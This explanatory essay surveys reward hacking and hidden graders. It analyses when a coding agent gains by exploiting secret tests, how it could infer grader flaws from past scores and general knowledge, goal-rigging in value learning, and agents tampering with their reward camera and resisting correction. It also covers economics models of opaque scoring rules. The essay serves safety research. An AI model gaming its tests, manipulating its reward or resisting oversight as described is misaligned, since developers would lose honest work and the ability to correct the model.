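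In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) responded with a version that adds random noise both to the comparison with the previous best and to the score it releases. Its error shrinks roughly as 1/*n*^0.4 instead of 1/*n*^(1/3). For 10,000 labels, that is about 0.025 instead of 0.046, leaving out constants and logarithms. Hardt also proves that no method can improve on the original rate if its reported scores stay close to the actual ones.

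A related defence protects a holdout set, the data that researchers keep out of training to check a model. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) uses purely random data to show why this defence is needed. A simulated analyst had 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases, each with 10,000 random variables. The analyst kept variables that happened to correlate with the labels in both sets and combined 500 of them into a model. The model scored over 63% on the holdout set, though its true accuracy could be no better than 50%.

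Their remedy, Thresholdout, compares a model's result on the training data with its result on the holdout set. If the two are close, it returns the training result, so the analyst learns only that they agree. If they differ, it returns the holdout result with noise added. In the experiment, this prevented the analyst from overfitting the holdout set. The number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, but each case of overfitting it detects uses up part of a limited budget, and it stops answering when the budget runs out.

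Dwork and colleagues explain a more general limit. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can use *n* cases to accurately answer more than about *n*² questions when an adversary chooses each question based on the previous answers. With 10,000 cases, the limit is on the order of 100 million questions. The Ladder avoids this limit by tracking only the best score so far.

These defences fit reinforcement learning poorly. GRPO needs a score for every patch in a group, and a Ladder would return the same earlier score for most of them. The defences also address only the error that comes from using a limited sample of tests. If no hidden test runs the program on an empty file, and the designers would not have included such a test in a larger collection either, neither the Ladder nor Thresholdout can detect that a patch that ignores empty files scores too high.

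*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public and final rankings in more than one hundred Kaggle contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Blum and Hardt suggest that contestants may avoid overfitting if they only check whether a new entry clearly beats their old one, because they then use the scores much as the Ladder would release them. Contestants were also mostly trying to predict well, since the final ranking used labels that were not used for the public scores. Their results are therefore weak evidence about a training algorithm that uses every score it gets and only optimizes those scores.

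### Acting on a partial model

An agent that can reason about its grader may not need thousands of scores. Suppose passing the hidden tests is worth 1 to a coding agent. Honest work passes with probability 0.6 and takes 0.3 in effort, so it is worth 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 on average. An exploit takes only 0.05 in effort. If the agent believes the exploit will pass with probability *q*, it expects to gain *q* − 0.05, which is more than 0.3 whenever *q* exceeds 0.35. So the agent can prefer the exploit even if it thinks the exploit will probably fail.

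A penalty for failed exploits raises the *q* an agent needs before trying one. If a failed exploit loses the agent a further 1, because someone recognises it as an attempt to cheat, the exploit is worth *q* − (1 − *q*) − 0.05, which exceeds 0.3 only when *q* is above 0.675. In general, a penalty of *f* sets the threshold at (0.35 + *f*)/(1 + *f*), so a penalty of 9 would require a *q* above 0.935.

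This works only if the grader can distinguish a failed exploit from a failed honest attempt. Honest work fails four times in ten, so if the grader subtracts the extra 1 for every failure, its average falls to −0.1. The exploit then becomes the better choice at any *q* above 0.475. Automatic tests usually can't make the distinction, since a failed test looks the same whether the programmer was careless, unlucky or dishonest.

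Secrecy affects *q*. It is most effective when it leaves the agent's belief just below the threshold, and least effective when the agent has good reasons to expect the exploit to pass anyway. It is also less effective when the agent can experiment. Suppose there is no penalty, and the agent thinks there is a 20% chance that an exploit works on every task and an 80% chance that it never works. On a single task, the exploit is worth 0.15 and honest work 0.3. But if the agent faces three similar tasks and sees its scores, it can try the exploit on the first and then use whichever method is better. This is worth 1.01, compared with 0.9 for doing all three tasks honestly. With a penalty of 1 for failed exploits, the same experiment is worthwhile only if there are at least nine tasks.

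An agent can base its beliefs about a secret grader partly on general knowledge. A language model has read textbooks on software testing, complaints about bad tests and discussions of reward hacking. It can know, without having seen any particular test, that automatic tests tend to cover ordinary inputs better than strange ones. Such reading can also change how much a model hacks. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found this effect when it trained models on invented documents that discussed reward hacking but did not demonstrate it.

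Past scores are a second source of information, even when they come from other tasks. Suppose an agent starts with no idea how often graders overlook a certain omission and treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Its initial estimate is 0.5, which is enough to choose the exploit when there is no penalty. If the omission passes on one task, the estimate rises to two-thirds. If it passes on a second, the estimate rises to three-quarters, which is above the threshold of 0.675. When designers write each new set of secret tests the same way as the last, the agent can therefore learn much about the new tests from its old scores.

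An agent can also guess how people are likely to have built the grader. For example, if it knows that coding tasks often reuse the developers' own tests, it can expect those tests to concentrate on the reported bug and neglect everything else. Similarly, human subjects in psychology experiments often guess what an experiment is about and adjust their behaviour to fit. Psychologists call the clues that prompt these guesses "demand characteristics". According to *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, leading language models have moved from hacks they found by accident towards hacks they worked out by reasoning about how people evaluate them.

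### Idiosyncratic and generalising hacks

How much an agent has to know depends on the kind of hack. The researcher Beren Millidge distinguishes "high complexity" hacks from "low complexity" ones. A high-complexity hack is an idiosyncratic sequence of moves that happens to maximise one reward very precisely, like some strategies that early agents learned in Atari games. Millidge compares it to overfitting. A low-complexity hack is a simple strategy that generalises because it exploits a feature that the reward has in many situations.

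The majority vote over random lists is idiosyncratic in this sense. It encodes facts about 10,000 particular labels, takes thousands of scores to construct, and does not work on any other answer key. Organisers can defeat it by scoring with labels they have never used before. A coding agent that skips unusual inputs is using a hack that generalises, because it needs almost no information about a given set of tests and the same shortcut will work on new tests written in the same way.

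*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* describes a clear example of a hack that generalises. Researchers asked language models to solve puzzles by finding a rule, such as "trains with red cars go east". The grader checked whether a model's answer classified the trains correctly. After reinforcement learning on such puzzles, models stopped looking for rules and listed each train's direction instead. This works whatever the hidden rule is, so a designer could not stop it by keeping the rule secret and changing it for every puzzle. It would help if the grader tested the answer on trains the model had not seen.

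Secrecy therefore protects best against hacks that depend on details, and even then only while the agent gets few scores. Millidge thinks the hacks now appearing in leading models are firmly of the generalising kind. He also argues that such a hack may be the true maximum of the reward, with honest behaviour only a temporary stopping point on the way to it. If so, the outcome would depend more on how long and how hard the training algorithm searches than on what the agent knows at the start.

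### Where ignorance does get in the way

Ignorance still makes deliberate hacking less reliable. Skalse and colleagues' theorem implies that an agent with an imperfect copy of a reward will misrank some policies, possibly including some of its planned hacks. Errors can also accumulate more over longer plans. For errors about the environment, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives a planning horizon within which a looser standard of accuracy is guaranteed to hold. If a hack needs ten steps and the agent has an independent 90% chance of getting each one right, the whole plan succeeds about 34.9% of the time, just below the 35% at which the exploit beats honest work in the example without a penalty.

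An agent that compares many possible exploits will also tend to pick one it overrates. Suppose it considers 20 exploits, each with a 0.2 chance of passing, and its estimates of those chances have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate will average about 0.39. This is above the threshold of 0.35, so the agent will usually submit that exploit and earn an average of 0.15 when it could have earned 0.3.

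The agent does lose reward this way, and if training continues, low scores should discourage the habit. But the designers still don't have an honest patch. Hiding the reward function made the hack fail, which helps only if someone notices the failure before using the work. If the agent acts on its beliefs after training, when no one is scoring it, they may never be corrected.

### A reward that teaches the task but not its flaws

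Cryptography can supply a reward that no practical agent could predict. A keyed pseudorandom function combines a secret key with any text and returns bits that no efficient method can distinguish from coin flips without the key. A grader could apply one to each patch and give a reward of 1 if the first bit is a 1. No matter how many scores the agent had collected, any patch it had not tried would still have even odds of earning the reward. This comes as close as possible to meeting the condition that no agent can model the reward.

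Such a reward could not teach anyone to fix bugs, because a sound patch and a blank file would be equally likely to score. Its unpredictability would only prevent the agent from choosing a winning patch in advance. The agent could still find one by blind search, in two tries on average, and could submit it forever if the grader accepted repeats.

An agent can therefore learn from a reward only if the reward is partly predictable. The implemented reward is the intended reward plus an error. The designers want the agent to learn the intended reward and nothing about the error, but the agent receives only the sum of the two. Whether it can learn one without the other depends on the kind of error.

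Secrecy can protect a grader when its errors are random. Suppose a patch should meet ten known requirements, but checking each one takes substantial resources, so the grader secretly draws four to check each time. Over many patches, every requirement affects the score equally, so the agent can learn all ten. The grader can use a keyed function to keep the agent from predicting which six will go unchecked next time. A patch that ignores one requirement passes with probability 0.6. With the values from the earlier example and a further penalty of 1 for a failed exploit, that is too low for the exploit to be worth trying. If the grader checked only three requirements, the probability would be 0.7 and it would be. The list of requirements can be public, because only the draw has to remain secret.

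This method requires designers to know what to check. They can get some protection against unknown flaws by having different people write several sets of tests, for example five, and secretly choosing one set for each patch. Exploiting a flaw in only one set then works a fifth of the time, which is below even the 0.35 threshold, but a flaw in two sets works two-fifths of the time, which is above it. A flaw common to all five works every time, so an agent can learn it as easily as any real feature of the task.

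Common flaws are hard to hide. An agent may learn from its scores both that dates must appear in the right format and that empty files do not matter. Both patterns are stable, and nothing in the scores distinguishes the task requirement from the mistake. To scramble the second pattern while preserving the first, the designers would have to know which one was the mistake, and in that case they could fix it by adding a test for empty files.

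They may still be able to stop training after the agent learns the task but before it finds the hack. If an agent learns the task from a few thousand scores, and a hack turns up only once in 100,000 attempts, a run that stops after 3,000 scores has about a 3% chance of finding it. In an example run from EleutherAI, the measure of reward hacking rose about five times more slowly than the reward, which would leave some room for stopping early. Limiting the number of scores protects only against flaws that are harder to learn than the task. A hack that works everywhere, such as listing the trains instead of finding the rule, may be easier to learn.

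## Agents that are uncertain about their intended reward

The agents discussed so far try to raise their implemented reward, or training pushes them toward doing so. Designers could instead give an agent the intended reward as its goal, even though it cannot observe that reward directly. The agent would then treat its scores as evidence about what people want. Fooling the grader would only make that evidence less reliable, so the agent seems to lose its motive to hack. This proposal differs from hiding a coding agent's tests because the hidden reward is the intended one, not the implemented one.

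### The sealed envelope

The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated the idea with an AI whose final goal is to realise, as fully as possible, the values described in a note sealed in an envelope. The AI can't see the note, but it can assign probabilities to hypotheses about its contents. If it knows who wrote the note, it can study that person's books and conclude that human welfare is a more likely subject than paperclips. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, notes that such an AI would have little incentive to harm people while pursuing its goal, since it would think that harming them probably violates the values in the note.

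For example, suppose the AI is 90% confident that the note condemns deceiving people, which would make a certain deception worth −100. It assigns the other 10% to values that the deception would serve, which would make the deception worth +50. The deception's expected value is −85, so the AI refrains. Learning more would change the AI's probabilities but not its goal, so it has no reason to resist learning.

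*Superintelligence 21*, a post for a reading group on Bostrom's book, compares value learning with reinforcement learning. In its example, an AI's owner calls some of its actions "friendly". A reinforcement learner might come to care about hearing the word as often as possible, and would then trick its owner into saying it. A value learner treats the word as evidence about something hidden that it cares about. It gains nothing by tricking its owner, because the trick makes the word less reliable evidence.

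One commenter on the post objected that the AI cannot tell the label from the thing it labels. An action counts as a positive example when the owner calls it "friendly," so forcing the owner to say the word is as consistent with the past data as behaving kindly is. Another commenter replied that this depends on what the AI believes about cause and effect. If it believes that the owner says "friendly" because an action already was friendly, it will not expect forcing the owner to say the word to make an action friendly. The reply is sound, but the AI cannot get that belief from the labels alone, so someone has to supply it.

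The AI's safety depends on what the note in the envelope says, not on whether the envelope stays sealed. An AI with this goal has every reason to open it. If the note describes the right values in full, reading it makes the AI more useful and no more dangerous. If the note only asks for less visible clutter, an AI that reads it may start hiding things in the wrong cabinets. Petersen makes the related point that Bostrom's proposal shifts much of the difficulty to the "value criterion", the description that determines which values count as the right ones.

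### When any score may be wrong

Treating scores as evidence helps only if the agent can work out how far to trust them. In 2017, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, put this problem into mathematical form. Each state *s* of the world has an intended reward *Ṙ(s)*, which they call the true reward. A corruption function *C* converts it into the observed reward, which is the only one the agent sees:

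*R̂(s) = C(s, Ṙ(s))*.

In their example, a household robot gets the maximum score whenever it stands in the shower, because its reward sensor short-circuits there. *C* returns 1 in the shower, whatever the intended reward is, and returns the intended reward unchanged in rooms where the sensor works. *C* can also describe a bug, a badly written rule or a hijacked reward channel.

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" measures an agent's performance by its regret, which is how much less intended reward it collects than an agent that knew the truth from the start. Its first theorem, a "no free lunch" result, shows that if every intended reward function and every corruption function is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy.

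A two-room example shows where the half comes from. The robot sees a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen, and these scores may be either correct or reversed. A robot that spends a fraction *f* of its time in the shower loses 1 − *f* per step if they are correct and *f* if they are reversed. One of these losses is always at least 0.5, which is half the largest possible loss of 1. Baking cakes in the kitchen is no safer than standing in the shower, because the robot has no evidence about whether the scores are correct or reversed.

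An agent can't be expected to cope with arbitrary corruption, so Everitt and colleagues made the problem easier by assuming that at most *q* states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that many states have high intended reward. They then compared an ideal agent that maximises observed reward with one that maximises expected intended reward and uses what it observes only as evidence, like the AI with the envelope.

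Both agents can fail almost completely. For any *q* above 1, some class of environments meets all the assumptions and still gives both a long-run regret of 1 − 1/|*S*| per step, where |*S*| is the number of states. With 100 states, that is 0.99 out of a possible 1. The second agent visits every state, cannot tell which ones are corrupt, and settles on the observed score that best indicates a high intended reward. If the shower shows that score, the agent moves there and stays, even though it isn't trying to cheat.

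This is a worst-case result. By construction, the second agent does as well as possible on average over its own beliefs, so it will usually do well if those beliefs are good. But the result undermines the claim that being unable to see the true goal is itself a protection. The problem here arises only because the agent doesn't know the intended reward, since an agent that could see it and wanted to do the right thing would walk straight out of the shower.

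### Cross-checking and holding back

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it, so if that state inflates the reward, the agent gets no other evidence to correct it. Everitt and colleagues' main remedy is "decoupled" feedback, which lets the agent learn about one state while it is in another. For example, a robot in the kitchen could ask someone there whether standing in the shower is useful.

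Suppose the robot knows that at most one of two rooms distorts what it perceives there. In each room it receives a report on the value of both rooms, and each report gives the first room a value of 0 and the second a value of 1. The robot can believe the reports, because they could be wrong only if both rooms distorted its perception. If each room reported only on itself, the robot could not rule out that both rooms were worth 0, or that both were worth 1. In general, the agent's long-run regret falls to zero if it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2*q* states, where *q* is the maximum number of corrupt states. In the second case, honest reports outnumber corrupt ones.

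Careful laboratory evaluations could meet the first condition, and stories about human life could meet the second, since an agent can hear them almost anywhere. Inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent infers people's goals by watching them act, is a borderline case. Researchers had disagreed about whether corrupt evidence could mislead such an agent, given that the agent has no incentive to corrupt the evidence. Everitt and colleagues constructed an example in which it does. In one state, the agent misperceives the human as trying to stay there. Its observations in other states give it no evidence about what the human wants in that one, so it stays there permanently, against the human's wishes.

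Cross-checking works best when errors depend on where the agent is. Errors in a coding agent's hidden tests usually depend on the patch instead. If the tests never run the program on an empty file, they will give the same careless patch too high a score on every machine. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that mistaken evaluations of this kind probably need different assumptions.

When cross-checking isn't possible, they suggest a "quantilising" agent, which picks at random among states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, instead of choosing the one with the highest. Under their assumptions, a suitable threshold keeps the long-run regret below 1 − (1 − √(*q*/|*S*|))². If one state in a thousand is corrupt, this bound is about 0.06.

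"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" tests a quantilising agent, which chooses at random among states with high observed reward. The test used a small grid with a few goal tiles worth 0.9 and one corrupt tile that showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. Over 100 runs of a million steps, a standard learning algorithm averaged an observed reward of 0.92 and an intended reward of 0.01. The quantilising agent averaged 0.92 and 0.77, but its results varied widely between runs because it sometimes picked the corrupt tile.

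The method relies on hacks being rare among high-scoring options, which may not be true. About a quarter of the passing patches that Zhang and colleagues collected were wrong, so an agent choosing among them at random would often submit a wrong one, though it would not favor wrong patches.

### The stated reward as a clue

An agent can also learn from the way people write reward functions. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from the observation that designers choose a reward with particular situations in mind, so the reward is good evidence of what they want in those situations and poor evidence of what they want in others.

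In the running example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She tests her reward function on maps of grass and dirt but never considers lava, so the function doesn't assign lava a sensible reward. A robot that takes the function literally may drive through lava.

The alternative is to work backwards from Alice's choice. Let *v* be the reward she stated and *w* a candidate for the one she intended. The method assumes that

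*P(v | w) ∝ exp(β U(w, v))*,

where *U(w, v)* is how much of the intended reward *w* a robot would be expected to earn by optimising *v* on the training maps, and *β* measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate *w*, given that she chose *v*. The training maps contain no lava, so every candidate value for lava predicts the same behaviour there. Her choice is therefore no evidence about lava, and the robot remains as unsure about it as it was at the start.

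Uncertainty alone does not make a robot careful. Suppose a robot thinks crossing a patch of lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10, and the shorter route across it adds 2 to the reward. The lava's average value is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot instead plans for the worst of the reward functions it considers possible. In that case, the shortcut earns 8 less than going round, so the robot goes round.

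They also built a version in which the robot could hack its reward. Its two sensors agreed about every kind of terrain in training, but in the test one registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. A robot that took its reward literally might head for the lava if it was closer than the real target. The robot using inverse reward design treated both sensors as equally likely to be the one Alice meant, so it went to the target on which they agreed.

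The uncertain robot entered lava less often than the literal robot in both versions. It also did so in a harder version, where it had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements of each cell, and Alice had fitted her reward to samples of the three terrains she knew about. All the methods did much worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into one of those three terrains, because the classifier sometimes labeled lava as the target.

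This method requires the robot to read the stated reward and know the conditions under which Alice tested it, so it would not work with a secret reward. A coding agent of this kind would do better if it could see all its tests. If none of them used an empty file, it would conclude that the tests gave no information about what people wanted in that case, and it might handle empty files properly to be safe. An agent that maximises its score would skip handling empty files if it saw the same tests, because the extra work would not raise its score.

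Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that plans for the worst avoids unfamiliar things that are valuable, such as a pot of gold, as well as harmful ones, such as lava. They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be important.

### Agents that steer what they learn

Asking questions creates another problem if the agent can influence the answers. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) described a conflict between following current values and learning new ones, which can give an agent a reason to manipulate how people choose its values. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) worked out when an agent has such a reason if it learns its reward while pursuing it.

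Armstrong and colleagues compare the agent to a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. The child gets a reward of 10 for succeeding as a banker and 1 for succeeding as a doctor. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose its own goal by choosing which parent to ask. They call such a learning process "riggable", because the agent's actions change which reward function it should expect to end up with.

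A riggable process can make an agent do things that are bad by every standard it is considering. If asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1 point in either career, the child still asks her to get the easier goal, since 10 − 1 is more than the 1 point it would get as a doctor.

The agent may also avoid learning which reward is intended. In one experiment, an agent moved around a small grid with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south and a parent on either side. Each move reduced its reward by 0.1. Both parents would have said "doctor", but until the agent asked, it treated the two careers as equally likely to be the right one. The money would give a reward of 10 if it matched the right career, so the agent's expected reward for going straight to it was 4.9 (half of 10, minus 0.1). The agent did so and received −0.1 under the reward that either parent would have given it, when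 it could have received 0.9 by fetching the stethoscope.

An agent that cannot shift the average outcome of its learning process can still manipulate that process. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess program that tosses a coin to decide which side it plays, and is meant to be rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the goals, so that it is rewarded if its own side loses. Each goal still has a probability of one half, so the process is "unriggable". The program still swaps them, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

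The paper also sets out a stronger property. A learning process is "uninfluenceable" if the correct reward depends only on facts about the world that the agent's actions cannot alter. In the paper's version of the envelope example, an agent told to maximise the reward that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago cannot manipulate that reward. If the instruction instead refers to what will be in the envelope an hour from now, the agent can write the note itself. The designers can fix this by asking for the reward that someone *would have* written if they had never switched the agent on. The agent can still put its own note in the envelope, but doing so gives it no information about what that person would have written. In theory, the same method makes any learning process uninfluenceable.

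This approach is less flexible. Armstrong and colleagues write that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running, so designers have to settle a great deal in advance. They would also have to define "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for a machine. And an agent that cannot steer its evidence can still be misled by it, as the robot in the shower was.

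### Objections

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne doubt that an advanced agent would keep treating the reward it receives as a clue to the intended one. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, their 2022 paper, imagines a magic box that displays a number from 0 to 1 showing how good the world is. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains that the box removes the problem of measuring what people want, but that a problem remains. Something still has to carry the number to the agent, such as a camera pointed at the box and a program that reads the image.

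Two hypotheses now fit everything the agent has seen. Its reward may be the number on the box, or it may be the number the camera sees. The agent can test this by holding a piece of paper with a "1" on it in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.6 and the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability of only 10%, its expected reward for one step with the paper is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.64, which is more than the 0.6 it would get by leaving the camera alone. The test also shows the agent which hypothesis is right. The program reports a 1, and from then on the agent has a reason to keep the paper in place and to stop anyone from removing it. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter concluded that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with human survival.

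The argument assumes, among other things, that the agent gives up little by running the experiment and does not start out strongly convinced of the box hypothesis. It also concerns an agent that maximises the reward it receives. An agent whose goal was the number on the box would learn from the experiment only that a piece of paper can fool the camera. Cohen replies that nobody knows how to build that agent, because there is no clear way to turn actions, observations and a sentence such as "make the world better" into a program that does what the sentence means. Language models have narrowed this gap, since they can act on written instructions, but developers still train them on scores.

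The same ambiguity affects the agents described earlier that learn their goal from human feedback. The interview also covers designs that might avoid the problem, including agents that imitate people, plan only a short way ahead or avoid risk. A risk-averse agent might leave the camera alone because it has never seen what happens when the camera is covered.

The agent's hypotheses may also not include the intended reward. A commenter on *Superintelligence 21* asked why anyone should expect a pool of candidate goals to contain an adequate one. Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability from zero, so more evidence will not help an agent that has left out the intended reward. The agent may instead grow confident in the least bad candidate and pursue it as single-mindedly as any other flawed reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this limit. Their candidates are weighted sums of features,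 and if the robot perceived terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of the three would express what Alice wanted.

A broader set of candidates makes this less likely but raises a further objection. Designers who could not write down the right reward must now write down which rewards are possible, how probable each one is, and what counts as evidence for it. Mistakes in any of these can be as damaging as mistakes in the reward. The calculations also take a lot of computing power, and AI companies have not generally adopted these methods.

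The designers' new task can still be easier than the old one. Alice's robot could avoid lava even if she did not know that lava was dangerous or that it existed. She needed only a reasonable range of candidate reward functions and an accurate record of where she had tested her reward. Ordinary training in effect treats a single reward function as certainly correct, so even a crude estimate of the uncertainty would be closer to what designers know. How much the estimate helps depends on how often the agent can ask when it is unsure, because without answers its only safe response to an unfamiliar situation is to stay away.

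## Models of people gaming secret scoring rules

Lenders, universities and employers often keep their scoring rules secret to stop people from gaming them. Economists and computer scientists call this practice "opacity" and have built mathematical models of when it works. The models concern people who want a high score but know only part of the rule that produces it, which is similar to the position of an AI that cannot observe its reward function.

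Much of this work belongs to strategic classification, the study of rules for accepting or rejecting people who can change what the rule measures. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game in which a "Jury" publishes a rule and a "Contestant" then decides whether to alter the information the rule uses. In one example, a school learns that children from homes with many books tend to do well, and starts counting books when it admits students. Parents can then fill an attic with unread books to improve their children's chances of admission.

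Such changes take effort, and Contestant makes them only if acceptance is worth the effort. Jury can allow for this by raising the pass mark. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants from 0 to 100, and those who deserve a loan have true scores of 60 or more. Anyone can add up to 10 points, for example by opening extra credit cards, before the effort outweighs the value of the loan. If the bank announces a pass mark of 60, everyone with a true score of at least 50 gets a loan. If it announces 70, only people with true scores of at least 60 can reach it, so the bank makes no mistakes. But deserving applicants with true scores in the sixties then have to game the rule to get a loan.

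The bank could instead leave the pass mark at 60 and hide it. Hardt and colleagues warn that secrecy is "not a robust solution", because details may leak and outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. They designed their own methods for public rules, but accept that good performance may sometimes require secrecy.

### The price of opacity

In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) examined what happens when loan applicants have to learn a bank's secret rule from other people's results. The bank designs its rule, *f*, to withstand gaming by people who know it, but does not publish it. Each applicant sees *m* earlier applications with the bank's decisions and fits an approximate rule, *f̂*, to them. The applicant then makes the easiest change that would earn a loan under *f̂*, if the loan is worth the effort. The bank judges the resulting application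 by *f*.

A small mistake in *f̂* can change the outcome for many people. Suppose the pass mark is 70 and applicants believe it is 68. The two rules disagree only about scores from 68 up to 70, which Ghalme and colleagues call the disagreement set. But applicants with true scores from 60 to 68 raise their scores to 68 and stop there, and those between 68 and 70 do nothing because they think they already pass. The bank rejects everyone in this ten-point range, though all of them would have reached 70 if they had known it was the pass mark. They form the enlargement set, the people who get a different decision because they responded to *f̂* instead of *f*.

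Guessing too high does less damage. If applicants believe the pass mark is 72, those with true scores of 62 or more raise their scores to 72 and pass, though they do slightly more than they needed to. Only those with true scores between 60 and 62 lose out, because they think they can't reach the mark and give up.

The price of opacity is the bank's error rate when applicants respond to *f̂*, minus its error rate when they respond to *f*:

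*price = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)*.

Ghalme and colleagues prove that everyone in the enlargement set would get a loan under the public rule but is denied one under the secret rule. Secrecy therefore adds errors only when qualified applicants fail to meet a threshold they cannot see, so none of the added errors come from successful gaming. It removes errors only when the applicants who fail to meet the threshold are unqualified.

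The price must be positive if the enlargement set contains more than twice as many people as the public rule misjudges. Suppose the public rule misjudges 5% of applicants, and secrecy denies loans to 12% who would have received them under the public rule. Any unqualified people among the 12% are already part of the public rule's 5% error, so at most 5% of applicants are unqualified people whom secrecy correctly keeps out. At least 7% must then be qualified people whom it wrongly keeps out, so the price is at least two percentage points.

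In a simulation where half the applicants were qualified for a loan, secrecy raised the error rate by about 50 percentage points when each applicant had seen only a few decisions, because the lender rejected nearly everyone who was qualified. The increase fell to about 30 points by the time applicants had seen 100 decisions. It then stayed there, even though their estimates of the rule were almost perfect, because an applicant who slightly underestimates the required score still misses it. In a similar simulation, secrecy raised the error rate by about 35 points roughly half the time and had no effect otherwise, as one would expect if applicants guess too low about as often as too high.

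Ghalme and colleagues also used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a website where people lend to one another. They simulated how applicants would change six details, such as how much of their card limit they used. When applicants knew the rule, it was about as accurate as an ordinary rule applied to people who changed nothing, which got 84% of cases right. Hiding the rule lowered its accuracy by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few decisions, and by about 4 points when they had seen 4,096. The researchers counted applicants as qualified if Prosper had given them a good credit grade, so accuracy here means agreement with Prosper's grades, not whether people repaid their loans.

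With the smallest samples, roughly half of the qualified applicants lost loans that they would have received under a public rule. About half of all applicants were qualified, so this was about a quarter of the total. Secrecy raised the overall error rate by only 9 percentage points, so it must also have kept out many unqualified people. One applicant in the simulation would have received a loan with her original details, but the bank had refused almost everyone she was connected to on the site, so she misjudged the rule, changed her details and lost the loan.

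These results apply to a bank that sets a high bar because it expects applicants to know about it, and then doesn't tell them. Ghalme and colleagues call such a bank "optimistic". If nobody could guess anything about the rule, a secret pass mark of 60 would work perfectly in the example above, and no one would waste effort on extra credit cards. A bank that could predict its applicants' guesses could also allow for them when it set the bar. For one simulated population, secrecy made the bank more accurate however many decisions applicants saw.

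### Applicants who respond to old rules

Secrecy causes further problems for a bank that is still improving its rule. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, consider applicants who arrive one at a time and know the bank's past rules but not its current one. The applicants respond to a weighted average of the past rules, in which each rule counts *γ* times as much as the one that replaced it. When *γ* is near 0, they respond almost entirely to the latest rule they know of, and when it is near 1, they also give weight to much older rules.

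The mistake bound is the worst-case number of wrong decisions the bank makes while it learns a good rule. Shao and colleagues show that hiding the current rule can multiply this number by about 1/(1 − *γ*) in some settings and by a quantity called *k*ᵢₙ in others. They also give a method that limits the increase to a factor of roughly the product of the two.

The first factor reflects how long applicants remember old rules. Suppose a qualified applicant can afford to pay off a credit card or to keep an old account open, but not both. The bank has long rewarded the first and then discovers it should reward the second. Applicants keep paying off their cards until the new rule outweighs the old ones in their average, which takes seven rounds if *γ* is 0.9 and 69 if it is 0.99. Until then, the bank turns away people who deserve loans. If the bank had announced the change, applicants would have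 adjusted at once.

The second factor, *k*ᵢₙ, is the largest number of different profiles that applicants could change into the same profile. Under a public rule, someone who has no way to pass has no reason to change anything. If the bank wrongly rejects that person, it sees their true profile and can learn from the mistake. Under a secret rule, the same person may change their profile in the mistaken hope of passing. If 20 different profiles could have been changed into the one the bank sees, the bank cannot tell which of them it misjudged, so keeping the rule secret leaves it with less information about applicants.

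These are worst-case results for a bank that never randomises its rule, and they assume that at least one available rule would make no mistakes once applicants responded to it. They do not show that a typical bank would do worse by keeping its rule secret. But if applicants are less predictable than in the main model, and sometimes choose an option that looks slightly worse to them, the number of mistakes can grow without limit.

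### Revealing part of the rule

A bank can also reveal part of what it knows about its rule. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024), the bank truthfully tells applicants that its rule is one of several, and they act on how likely they think each one is.

Suppose two-thirds of loan applicants are qualified, a loan is worth 1 to an applicant, and an unqualified applicant can pay 0.75 to look qualified. If the bank announces that it accepts everyone who looks qualified, all the unqualified applicants pay, for a profit of 0.25 each, and the bank makes the wrong decision on a third of applicants. Suppose instead that the bank reveals only that it will use either this rule or a stricter one that rejects all unqualified applicants, even those who look qualified, and that applicants consider the two equally likely. The expected profit from paying is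 then 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, so nobody pays. Qualified applicants don't need to do anything, and the bank can apply the first rule without making a mistake.

Uncertainty works here for the same reason it can stop a coding agent from trying an exploit that is unlikely to pass. It works only if the disguise is expensive. If the disguise cost 0.05, it would be worth 0.45 even with a 50% chance of failure, and the bank's vagueness would not deter it.

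*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, June 2026) studies more cautious applicants, who change their details only if the change guarantees acceptance under every rule the bank might use. On one simulated dataset, the best public rule was 88.4% accurate. Accuracy rose to 94.5% when the bank named two possible rules and to 99.2% when it named three. The additional rules discouraged unqualified applicants from changing their details while leaving qualified ones a way to pass.

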